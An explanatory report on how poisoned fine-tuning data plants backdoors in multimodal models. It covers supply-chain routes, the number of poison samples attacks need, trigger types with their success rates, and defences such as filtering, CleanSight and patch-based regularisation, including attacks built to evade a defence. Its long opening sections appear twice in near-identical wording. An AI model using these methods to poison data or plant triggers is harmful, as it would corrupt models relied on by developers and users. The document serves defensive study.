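# Governance and data-supply controls against poisoned fine-tuning data in multimodal models

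## How poisoned data enters a fine-tuned multimodal model

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read forms and charts, and answer questions about pictures. To build one for a particular job, developers usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of the job done well. Those examples come from public datasets, paid annotators, other models, and customers. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of bad examples into this data. A poisoned model can pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when its input contains a signal the attacker chose.

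### What fine-tuning changes

Most multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that describe its content. A connector, sometimes called a projector or adapter, converts those numbers into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then uses the converted image and the user's question to produce an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. PandaGPT, the main test model in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), uses a small connector to join an existing encoder, ImageBind, to an existing language model, Vicuna.

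Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on example inputs paired with the answers it should give. For a multimodal model, each sample holds an image, a question or instruction, and a response. An ordinary one might pair a photograph of a kitchen with the question "What colour is the kettle?" and the answer "The kettle is red." Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the supplied answer becomes more probable. For an image I, a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity that training pushes down is

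loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, I)

averaged over all samples. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true or on who wrote it.

A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker inserted or altered to change what the model learns. Suppose the kitchen photograph carries a small patterned square in one corner, and the answer beside it is a refusal to help. One such sample teaches the model very little, but enough of them teach it to refuse whenever the square is there. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger, here the square, is present. The model still answers "red" on photographs without the square, so a developer who tests it on ordinary pictures sees nothing wrong.

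Refusals are the mildest case. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark from Fudan University, Singapore Management University and the University of Melbourne, also covers backdoors that make the model append an attacker's phrase to an otherwise correct answer, comply with harmful requests, swap one concept for another (a car becomes a banana), or describe the Mona Lisa instead of the picture it was given.

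Such an attack has a poison rate, which is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and an attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a developer fine-tunes on 10,000 samples and 50 of them are poisoned, the poison rate is 0.5%. If a tester then adds the trigger to 200 new images and the model gives the attacker's answer on 180, the attack success rate is 90%. Testers usually run images without the trigger too, because people would soon notice a backdoor that activates at random.

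### From the source to the deployed model

How much an attacker can do depends on what they control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who can change a fixed number of training examples in any way and wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. *BackdoorVLM* calls this a data-level attack and separates it from training-level attacks, in which the adversary also controls the training procedure. Data-supply controls, meaning measures on how developers source, record, check or admit training data, can stop a data-level attacker but not someone who edits the weights directly.

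Fine-tuning data often starts as images on the web. Whoever controls a site can change an image after a dataset's compilers have looked at it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of tampering with 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale collection of captioned images, at about $60. Compilers and later users can check for such changes if someone kept a record of the original files.

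With **public datasets**, the curators who select, clean and balance the samples could also poison them, as could anyone who later redistributes a copy. Some datasets have a built-in cross-check. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, as having ten crowd-sourced answers for each of its 1.1 million questions. One dishonest worker among ten would stand out. But someone who rehosts the whole dataset could alter all ten answers, and only a comparison with the original would reveal the change.

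**Paid annotators** are a more direct route into fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whose workforce an adversary could join, and that researchers have studied the practicality of this far less than that of tampering with web data. The contractor can have a second worker review each sample, and the developer can inspect deliveries, but both checks catch careless answers more easily than poisoned samples with tidy, plausible answers.

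Many training sets now include text written by other models. Souly and colleagues took their clean refusals from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *BackdoorVLM* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write some of its questions. Someone who tampered with the writing model or its prompts could affect thousands of samples without editing any of them individually. Probably only the developer who generated the text can check for this, and only if they kept the model version and the prompts.

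**Customers' uploads** reach the model through fine-tuning services, where a customer sends samples to a provider and gets back a customised model. The customer may have poisoned the samples on purpose or may be unknowingly passing on samples that someone else poisoned. The provider holds the data and can screen it, but the customer is more likely to know where it came from. For part of their study, Souly and colleagues sent poisoned datasets through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface. Zhang and colleagues also consider the reverse threat, in which the attacker controls the service itself and the customer cannot see how the training went.

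During **the training run**, an insider or a compromised service could add samples after every earlier check, or alter a model component directly. Published components are comparatively safe from alteration because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a defender can compare the checksum of a public encoder or language model with that of the official release. A checksum is a kind of hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. A connector newly trained by a third party has no official release to compare against. The attack in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* exploits this gap. In the main experiments, it modifies only the connector and leaves the encoder and the language model untouched.

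The last stage is **the deployed model**, where the attack works only if the trigger reaches the model. A user can upload the trigger, as can anyone able to place an image where the model will process it. The operator can inspect these inputs, and an outside examiner can carry out a model audit, which checks the trained model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. But a company that licensed the model from another firm will usually have none of the training data and can't work out later who supplied which sample. Provenance, the record of where a sample came from, who changed it and when, therefore has to be recorded earlier in the supply chain.

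### Where defences act

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the established defences against poisoning by when they operate, and this scheme fits the stages above.

A developer can filter poisoned samples out of a dataset before training. *TraceGuard* (2026) proposes such a filter for image-text data. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned samples it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean samples it wrongly removes. False positives can waste a lot of good data. At a rate of 5%, a filter would discard about 10,000 clean samples from a mostly clean set of 200,000.

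The remaining, model-side defences act on the model's training, its weights or its inputs in use. During training, a developer can change the procedure so that the model learns the link between trigger and answer less easily, which is the aim of *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026). After training, the developer can look for a backdoor or try to train it away with a trusted clean set, a small amount of data known to be free of poison. Zhang and colleagues object that this retraining requires data and computation and often damages the skill the developer fine-tuned the model for.

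Zhang and colleagues' own defence, CleanSight, acts on inputs while the model is in use. They observed that in a backdoored model, the trigger region of an image draws attention (the weight the language model gives to each part of its input) away from the text of the question. CleanSight measures the balance between image and text attention in the model's middle layers and compares it with the balance on a small set of clean inputs. If the difference is too large, it suppresses the image regions responsible. The team then trained backdoors designed to evade CleanSight, using nine combinations of attack and evasion strategy. The attack success rate fell to zero in seven combinations and to 7.4% and 4.2% in the other two, while CleanSight wrongly flagged up to 8% of clean inputs. These results are good, but the same team designed both the defence and the evasions, and CleanSight does not remove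 the backdoor from the model.

### How many poisoned samples it takes

Before October 2025, work on poisoning during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, generally assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, and a fixed percentage of it eventually becomes more than any realistic attacker could plant.

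Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size and the amount of clean training text. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model trained on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

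Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents planted the backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 were too few. The team measured success by perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means visibly degraded text, and with 250 documents the rise was above 200 by the end of training. Those documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned text, this roughly twentyfold difference should have affected the results.

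A second set of experiments resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often. The attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of samples used for a single update of the weights.

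The separate fine-tuning tests more closely resemble adapting a multimodal model. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. They repeated the tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, including a version with the language-switching backdoor. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training samples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

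The count does depend on dataset size, only very weakly. For the Llama tests, Souly and colleagues fitted the curve

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of training samples and β the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and success approaches a ceiling of 0.86 whatever n is. To hold success constant while n grows, the product 0.86^β · ln n has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises ln n from 6.9 to 11.5, and offsetting that takes an increase in β of ln(11.5/6.9) / −ln 0.86, or about 3.4. On this curve, three or four more poisoned samples make up for 99,000 more training samples. The team warns that other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact figure deserves little trust. The weakness of the dependence is visible in the raw results as well.

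Neither 250 nor 50 is a safe limit, because the number of poisoned samples an attack needs depends on how the model is trained. In the GPT-3.5-turbo tests with 1,000 samples, changing the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) shifted the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned samples came first and enough clean ones followed, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero.

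The team also tried to repair two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the language-switching backdoor by training them further on German questions with English answers. About a hundred such samples brought attack success below 30%, though not to zero. The result is encouraging, but the team had a large advantage over a developer facing an unknown backdoor, because it knew which behaviour to train against.

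Anthropic's summary of the study says it is unclear whether the main finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the full later training of a commercial model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model take harmful actions, which is more complicated to learn than producing gibberish. In a 4-billion-parameter model with a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack success rate was 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning and still 20.0% after two further stages of training. This result comes from a single run, and the measure favours the attacker because it counts one success in 32 attempts. Still, it suggests that ordinary later training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor.

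### What carries over to images

Souly and colleagues worked only with text. There is some reason to expect their result to hold for multimodal models when the trigger is a word or phrase, because these models contain a language model. Text-only data can also be used to poison multimodal models. The experiments in *Under the Skin* (2026) start from 13 public multimodal models in which the researchers had planted text triggers by fine-tuning on data from a text-only collection. A developer who screens only image-text pairs would miss poisoned examples that contain only text.

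Poisoning a model could take more samples with an image trigger than with a trigger phrase, and the number could depend on what the image trigger looks like. A phrase reaches the language model intact, but a mark on a picture first passes through the encoder and the connector, either of which may blur or lose it. The encoder is often frozen during fine-tuning, in which case it never learns to detect the mark.

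*BackdoorVLM* gives the clearest evidence of how the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends on the trigger. It fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 20,000 clean samples mixed with poisoned ones. With 200 poisoned samples (roughly 1%), a text trigger produced the planted refusal almost every time in both models. At the same rate, a small image patch produced it in 0% of cases in LLaVA and 5.2% in Qwen, while a faint pattern over the whole image produced it in 97.3% and 64.3%. With about 1,000 poisoned samples, the patch worked in 99.3% of cases in LLaVA. When the attacker used a word and a patch together, the models mostly learned the word and ignored the patch.

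So the type of trigger can change the amount of poison required several-fold. We can't tell from these experiments whether the number of poisoned samples or their rate was responsible, because the clean set stayed at 20,000 throughout. Other multimodal results from 2026 help only partly. In *Phantasia* (2026), 1,000 poisoned samples gave an attack success rate of 73.07% on questions about images, and 3,000 gave 73.27%. This is consistent with a threshold already passed, but 1,000 was the smallest amount tried, so the threshold could be anywhere below it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on just 3,000 samples, and the backdoor failed to form at a poison rate of 0.1%, or three samples.

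My reading of the text results, that clean data dilutes poison hardly at all, is therefore plausible for images and unproven.

### Why a percentage alone misleads

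## How poisoned data enters a fine-tuned multimodal model

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read forms and charts, and answer questions about pictures. To build one for a particular job, developers usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of the job done well. Those examples come from sources such as public datasets, paid annotators, other models and customers. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants bad examples among them. The resulting model can pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when its input contains a signal the attacker chose.

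### What fine-tuning changes

Most multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that describe its content. A connector, which some papers call a projector or adapter, converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted image and the user's question and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. PandaGPT, the main test model in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), is built this way, with a small connector joining an existing encoder, ImageBind, to an existing language model, Vicuna.

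Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on example inputs paired with the answers it should give. For a multimodal model, each sample holds an image, a question or instruction, and a response. An ordinary one might pair a photograph of a kitchen with the question "What colour is the kettle?" and the answer "The kettle is red." Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the supplied answer becomes more probable. For an image I, a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity that training pushes down is

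loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, I)

averaged over all samples. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true or on who wrote it.

A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker inserted or altered to change what the model learns. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen has a small patterned square in one corner and is paired with a refusal to help. One such sample teaches the model very little, but enough of them teach it to refuse whenever the square is present. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern in an image or text that activates it is called a trigger. The model still answers normally when the square is absent, so a developer who tests it on ordinary photographs sees nothing wrong.

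Backdoors that make a model refuse requests are a mild case. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark from Fudan University, Singapore Management University and the University of Melbourne, also covers backdoors that add an attacker's phrase to an otherwise correct answer or replace one concept with another (a car becomes a banana). It also includes backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests or describe the Mona Lisa instead of the image it was given.

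Two numbers describe a backdoor attack. The poison rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a developer fine-tunes on 10,000 samples and 50 of them are poisoned, the poison rate is 0.5%. If a tester then adds the trigger to 200 new images and the model gives the attacker's answer for 180, the attack success rate is 90%. Testers usually run images without the trigger too, because a backdoor that activated at random would soon be noticed.

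### From the source to the deployed model

How much an attacker can do depends on which parts of the training process they control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who can change a fixed number of training examples however they like and who wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. *BackdoorVLM* calls this a data-level attack and separates it from training-level attacks, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure. Data-supply controls, which govern how developers source, record, check or admit training data, can stop a data-level attacker but not someone who edits the weights directly.

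Fine-tuning data often starts as images on the web. Whoever controls a site can change an image after a dataset's compilers have looked at it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost at about $60 for tampering with 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale collection of captioned images. Compilers and later users can check for such changes if someone recorded what the original files looked like.

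With public datasets, the people who curate the data (select, clean and balance the samples) and anyone who later redistributes a copy can also tamper with it. Some datasets have a built-in cross-check. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, has ten crowd-sourced answers for each of its 1.1 million questions. One dishonest worker among ten would stand out. But someone who rehosts the whole dataset could alter all ten answers, and only a comparison with the original would reveal the change.

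Paid annotators are a more direct route into fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather this data from outside contractors, whose workforce an adversary could join. They add that researchers know less about how practical this is than about tampering with the web. The contractor can have a second worker review each sample, and the developer can inspect deliveries, but both checks are better at catching careless answers than poisoned samples with tidy, plausible ones.

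Poisoned data can also enter through text written by other models. Souly and colleagues took their clean refusals from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *BackdoorVLM* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write some of its questions. Someone who tampered with the model writing the text, or with its prompts, could affect thousands of samples without editing any of them individually. Probably only the developer who generated the text can check for this, and only if they kept a record of the model version and the prompts.

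Poisoned data can enter through a fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads samples and the provider returns a customised model. The customer may have poisoned the samples deliberately or may be unknowingly passing on samples that someone else poisoned. The provider can screen the data, but the customer is more likely to know where it came from. In part of their study, Souly and colleagues sent poisoned datasets through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface. Zhang and colleagues consider the reverse threat, in which the attacker controls the fine-tuning service and the customer can't see the training process.

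During the training run, an insider or a compromised service could add samples after all the earlier checks, or alter a model component instead of the data. Published components are comparatively safe from such tampering because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a defender can compare the checksum of a public encoder or language model (a short hash that changes if the file changes) with that of the official release. A connector newly trained by a third party has no official release to compare it with. The main experiments in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* exploit this gap by modifying only the connector and leaving the encoder and language model unchanged.

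Once the model is deployed, the attacker needs the trigger to reach it. A user can upload the trigger, and anyone who can place a picture where the model will process it can also deliver it. The operator can inspect these inputs, and an outside examiner can conduct a model audit, which checks the trained model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. But a company that licensed the model from another firm will usually hold none of the training data, and it can't work out afterwards who supplied which sample. Firms earlier in the supply chain therefore have to record each sample's provenance, which covers where it came from, who changed it and when.

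### Where defences act

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups the established defences against poisoning by when they operate, and its categories fit the stages above.

A developer can filter the dataset before training. *TraceGuard* (2026) proposes such a filter for multimodal data. Any filter has a recall, the share of poisoned samples it removes, and a false-positive rate, the share of clean samples it wrongly removes. On a set of 200,000 mostly clean samples, a 5% false-positive rate means losing about 10,000 good ones.

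The remaining, model-side defences act on the model's training, its weights or its inputs in use. A developer can change the training procedure so that the model links trigger to answer less easily, as *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) aims to do. Once the model is trained, the developer can look for a backdoor or try to train it away with a trusted clean set, a small body of data known to be free of poison. Zhang and colleagues object that this retraining requires data and computation and often damages the skill for which the developer fine-tuned the model.

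CleanSight, a defence developed by Zhang and colleagues, checks inputs while the model is in use. They observed that in a backdoored model, the trigger region of an image draws attention (the weight the language model gives to each part of its input) away from the text of the question. CleanSight compares the balance between image and text attention in the model's middle layers with that on a small set of clean inputs, and suppresses the image regions responsible when the difference is too large. Zhang and colleagues then trained backdoors to evade it, using nine combinations of attack and evasion strategy. The attack success rate fell to zero in seven of the nine, and to 7.4% and 4.2% in the others, while CleanSight wrongly flagged up to 8% of clean inputs. These results are good, but the same team designed both the defence and the evasions, and the backdoor remains in the model.

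### How many poisoned samples it takes

Before October 2025, work on poisoning during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, generally assumed that an attacker controls some fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, and the same percentage eventually becomes more poisoned text than any realistic attacker could plant.

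Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size and the amount of clean text. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model trained on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double the amount of clean text. They repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

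Adding 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor at every model size, while adding 100 did not. The measure of success was perplexity, which indicates how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger means visibly degraded text, and with 250 documents the rise was above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned text, this twentyfold dilution should have affected the results.

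A second set of experiments resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often. However, the attack required more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch (the group of samples used for a single update of the weights).

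The separate fine-tuning tests more closely resemble adapting a multimodal model. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. They repeated the tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, including a version with the language-switching backdoor. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training samples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

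The count does depend on dataset size, only very weakly. For the Llama tests, Souly and colleagues fitted the curve

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of training samples and β the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and success approaches a ceiling of 0.86 whatever n is. To hold success constant while n grows, the product 0.86^β · ln n has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises ln n from 6.9 to 11.5, and offsetting that takes an increase in β of ln(11.5/6.9) / −ln 0.86, or about 3.4. On this curve, three or four more poisoned samples make up for 99,000 more training samples. The team warns that other formulas would fit similar data, so the exact figure deserves little trust. The weakness of the dependence is visible in the raw results as well.

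The number of poisoned samples an attack needs depends on how the model is trained, so neither 250 nor 50 is a safe limit. In the GPT-3.5-turbo tests with 1,000 samples, changing the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) shifted the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In the Llama tests, success fell almost to zero when all the poisoned samples came first and enough clean ones followed.

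The team also tried to remove the language-switching backdoor from two GPT-3.5-turbo models by training them further on German questions with English answers. About a hundred such samples brought attack success below 30%, though not to zero. The result is encouraging, but the team had a large advantage over a developer facing an unknown backdoor because it knew which behaviour to train against.

Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the main finding holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides evidence on harmful behaviours and on survival through later training. It covers backdoors that make a model take harmful actions, which are more complicated to learn than producing gibberish.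 In a 4-billion-parameter model with a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack success rate was 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning and still 20.0% after two further stages of training. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked, which favours the attacker, and the result comes from a single run. Even so, it suggests that developers can't rely on ordinary later training to remove a backdoor.

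### What carries over to images

Souly and colleagues worked only with text, but a multimodal model contains a language model, so there is some reason to expect their result to hold when the trigger is a word or phrase. The poisoned data need not include images. *Under the Skin* (2026) planted text triggers in 13 public multimodal models using poisoned data that contained only text. A developer who screens only the image-text pairs would miss such data.

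A trigger phrase reaches the language model intact, but a visual trigger, such as a mark on a picture, first passes through the encoder and the connector, either of which may weaken or remove it. Developers also commonly freeze the encoder during fine-tuning, so it never learns to detect the mark. Image triggers could require more poisoned samples than text triggers, and the number could depend on what the trigger looks like.

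The clearest evidence comes from *BackdoorVLM*, which fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 20,000 clean samples mixed with poisoned ones. With 200 poisoned samples, a rate of roughly 1%, a text trigger produced the planted refusal almost every time in both models. A small image patch at the same rate produced it in 0% of cases in LLaVA and 5.2% in Qwen. With about 1,000 poisoned samples, the patch worked in 99.3% of cases in LLaVA. A faint pattern spread over the whole image worked even at the 1% rate, in 97.3% of cases in LLaVA and 64.3% in Qwen. When the attacker used a word and a patch together, the models mostly learned the word and ignored the patch.

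The type of trigger can change the amount of poison required several-fold. These experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data was responsible, because the clean set stayed at 20,000 throughout. Multimodal results from 2026 only partly resolve this. In *Phantasia* (2026), 1,000 poisoned samples gave an attack success rate of 73.07% on questions about images, and 3,000 gave 73.27%. The small difference is consistent with a threshold already passed, but 1,000 was the smallest amount tried, so the threshold could be anywhere below it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on just 3,000 samples, and the backdoor failed to form at a poison rate of 0.1%, or three samples. For image triggers, the idea that clean data hardly dilutes poison is therefore plausible but unproven.

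### Why a percentage alone misleads

If the count matters more than the share, a poison rate means little until one knows the size of the dataset.

| Training samples | Poisoned samples at a rate of 0.1% | Poison rate of 100 poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 3.3% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 200,000 | 200 | 0.05% |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.005% |

A developer who promises to keep poisoned samples below 0.1% sets a demanding standard for the smallest of these datasets, but in the largest, that limit allows twice as many poisoned samples as the image-patch attack on LLaVA needed.

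An overall percentage also doesn't show how an attacker divides poisoned samples among targets. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that instead aims to make multimodal models leak items from their training data. The attack used 100 poisoned samples for each of 100 targets in a set of 200,000 samples. That is around 5% of the data in total, but only 0.05% for any one target. The extraction rate for the targets rose from between 1% and 7% to 98%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary validation questions.

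A filter that removes most poisoned samples may still leave enough for a backdoor to work. Suppose 600 poisoned samples get into a set of 200,000 and a filter with 90% recall removes 540 of them. The poison rate drops from 0.3% to 0.03%, but the 60 remaining samples are within the range where the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor had a success rate above 80%.

Counting poisoned samples has limits as a way to judge how hard an attack is. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting data they control into a training set at all, since someone sure of placing a single web page could simply make the page longer. The useful figure for a developer is therefore how many samples one contributor, site or account can place in the training set before anyone else looks at them.

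## A training-time defence and the attacks it leaves

A developer who suspects that some training samples are poisoned can still change how the model learns from them. Tianmeng Fang and colleagues describe one way to do this in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*. Developers can use the method without knowing which samples are poisoned or what the trigger looks like. In their tests, it cut attack success rates from above 95% to between 27% and 61%.

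### Two views of every image

For each training sample, the method copies the image and alters one randomly placed patch of the copy, covering 1% to 5% of the area. It blanks the patch, fills it with noise or shuffles its contents, and leaves the question unchanged. The model then processes both versions, or views, and the training loss compares the results.

Fang and colleagues treat an answer that barely changes when a small random patch of the image is blanked as a sign of a backdoor, and they penalise it during training. A backdoored model has learned to give a fixed answer whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. Blanking a patch won't change that answer unless the patch happens to cover the trigger. A small patch in a random place usually misses a small trigger, and it hides at most 5% of a trigger that extends over the whole image. Without a trigger, the caption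 is less fixed. "A man rides a bicycle" and "a cyclist on a road" can both be right for the same street scene, and hiding part of the road may shift some probability from one to the other.

They add three terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The feature-consistency term compares the two views in the middle of the model:

L_patch = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖φᵢ − φ′ᵢ‖²

B is the number of samples in the batch, φᵢ is the list of numbers that a middle layer produces for sample i, and φ′ᵢ is the same list for the disturbed view. The squared double bars give the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Lowering this term trains the model to represent a picture in nearly the same way after a small local change, which should make it harder for a small trigger to control the output.

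The output-difference term compares the answers:

L_diff = (1/N) Σᵢₜ cos(pᵢₜ, p′ᵢₜ)

pᵢₜ lists the probability the model gives to every token in its vocabulary at position t of answer i, and p′ᵢₜ is the corresponding list for the disturbed view. N is the number of answer positions in the batch. Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 for identical lists and 0 when no token has a nonzero probability in both. Training lowers the loss, so this term pushes the two answers to be less similar.

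Suppose the next word of a clean caption is "man", "rider" or "boy", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the original view and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the disturbed one. The cosine similarity of the two distributions is 0.91, even though the most likely word has changed from "man" to "rider". A backdoored model that gives its planted word a probability of 98% in both views scores almost exactly 1, which is only slightly higher. Clean captions also contain words like "of" that are nearly certain in both views. The penalty therefore falls on clean samples too.

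Fang and colleagues argue that the near-identical answers of a backdoored sample produce an unusually strong training signal. The algebra doesn't support this, because training follows the slope of the loss rather than its size, and the slope of cosine similarity shrinks to zero as the two lists become identical. The term can still have an effect, since the two views rarely match exactly, but the explanation for it is weaker than they suggest.

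The third term discourages overconfidence. It uses entropy, which is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

Hᵢₜ = − Σᵥ pᵢₜ(v) log pᵢₜ(v)

L_ent = (1/N) Σᵢₜ max(0, H₀ − Hᵢₜ)

The first sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and H₀ is a minimum entropy that the developer chooses. The penalty applies only where the model's entropy falls below H₀. Without this term, the model could satisfy the output-difference term by putting nearly all its probability on one word in the first view and on a different word in the second.

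The full loss is

L = L_task + λ₁ L_patch + λ₂ L_diff + λ₃ L_ent

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and the three λs set how much each added term counts.

The feature-consistency and output-difference terms conflict. Later layers compute the answer from the middle layers' features, so two views with identical features would also get identical answers. Training therefore can't fully satisfy both terms, and λ₁ and λ₂ determine the compromise. On a clean sample, the two terms reward similar features but different captions for the two views, while L_task rewards the correct caption. Some drop in caption quality is to be expected.

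Processing every sample twice roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but the method adds no cost once the model is in use.

### Results on six attacks

Fang and colleagues tested three models, OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2. They poisoned 5% of a fine-tuning dataset called LADD so that the trigger would make a model generate the word "banana". They then had the models caption photographs from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and counted an attack as successful if "banana" appeared anywhere in the output.

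The table shows OpenFlamingo's results on COCO. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same image, with more credit for distinctive words.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | CIDEr, undefended | CIDEr, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.3% | 0.8% | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| BadNets | Visible patch in a fixed place | 98.9% | 48.7% | 1.5 | 45.5 |
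| Blended | Faint pattern over the whole image | 98.5% | 58.6% | 1.9 | 41.3 |
| LowFrequency | Gradual, nearly invisible changes across the image | 98.9% | 38.7% | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | 96.7% | 45.8% | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| InputAware | Pattern generated separately for each image | 98.1% | 27.1% | 80.4 | 84.6 |
| DualKey | Two triggers that must appear together | 98.9% | 30.7% | 79.6 | 83.7 |

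The first row shows that the defence lowers the caption score by about a tenth when the data contains no poison. A developer who adopts the method as a precaution therefore accepts this loss even if the data is clean.

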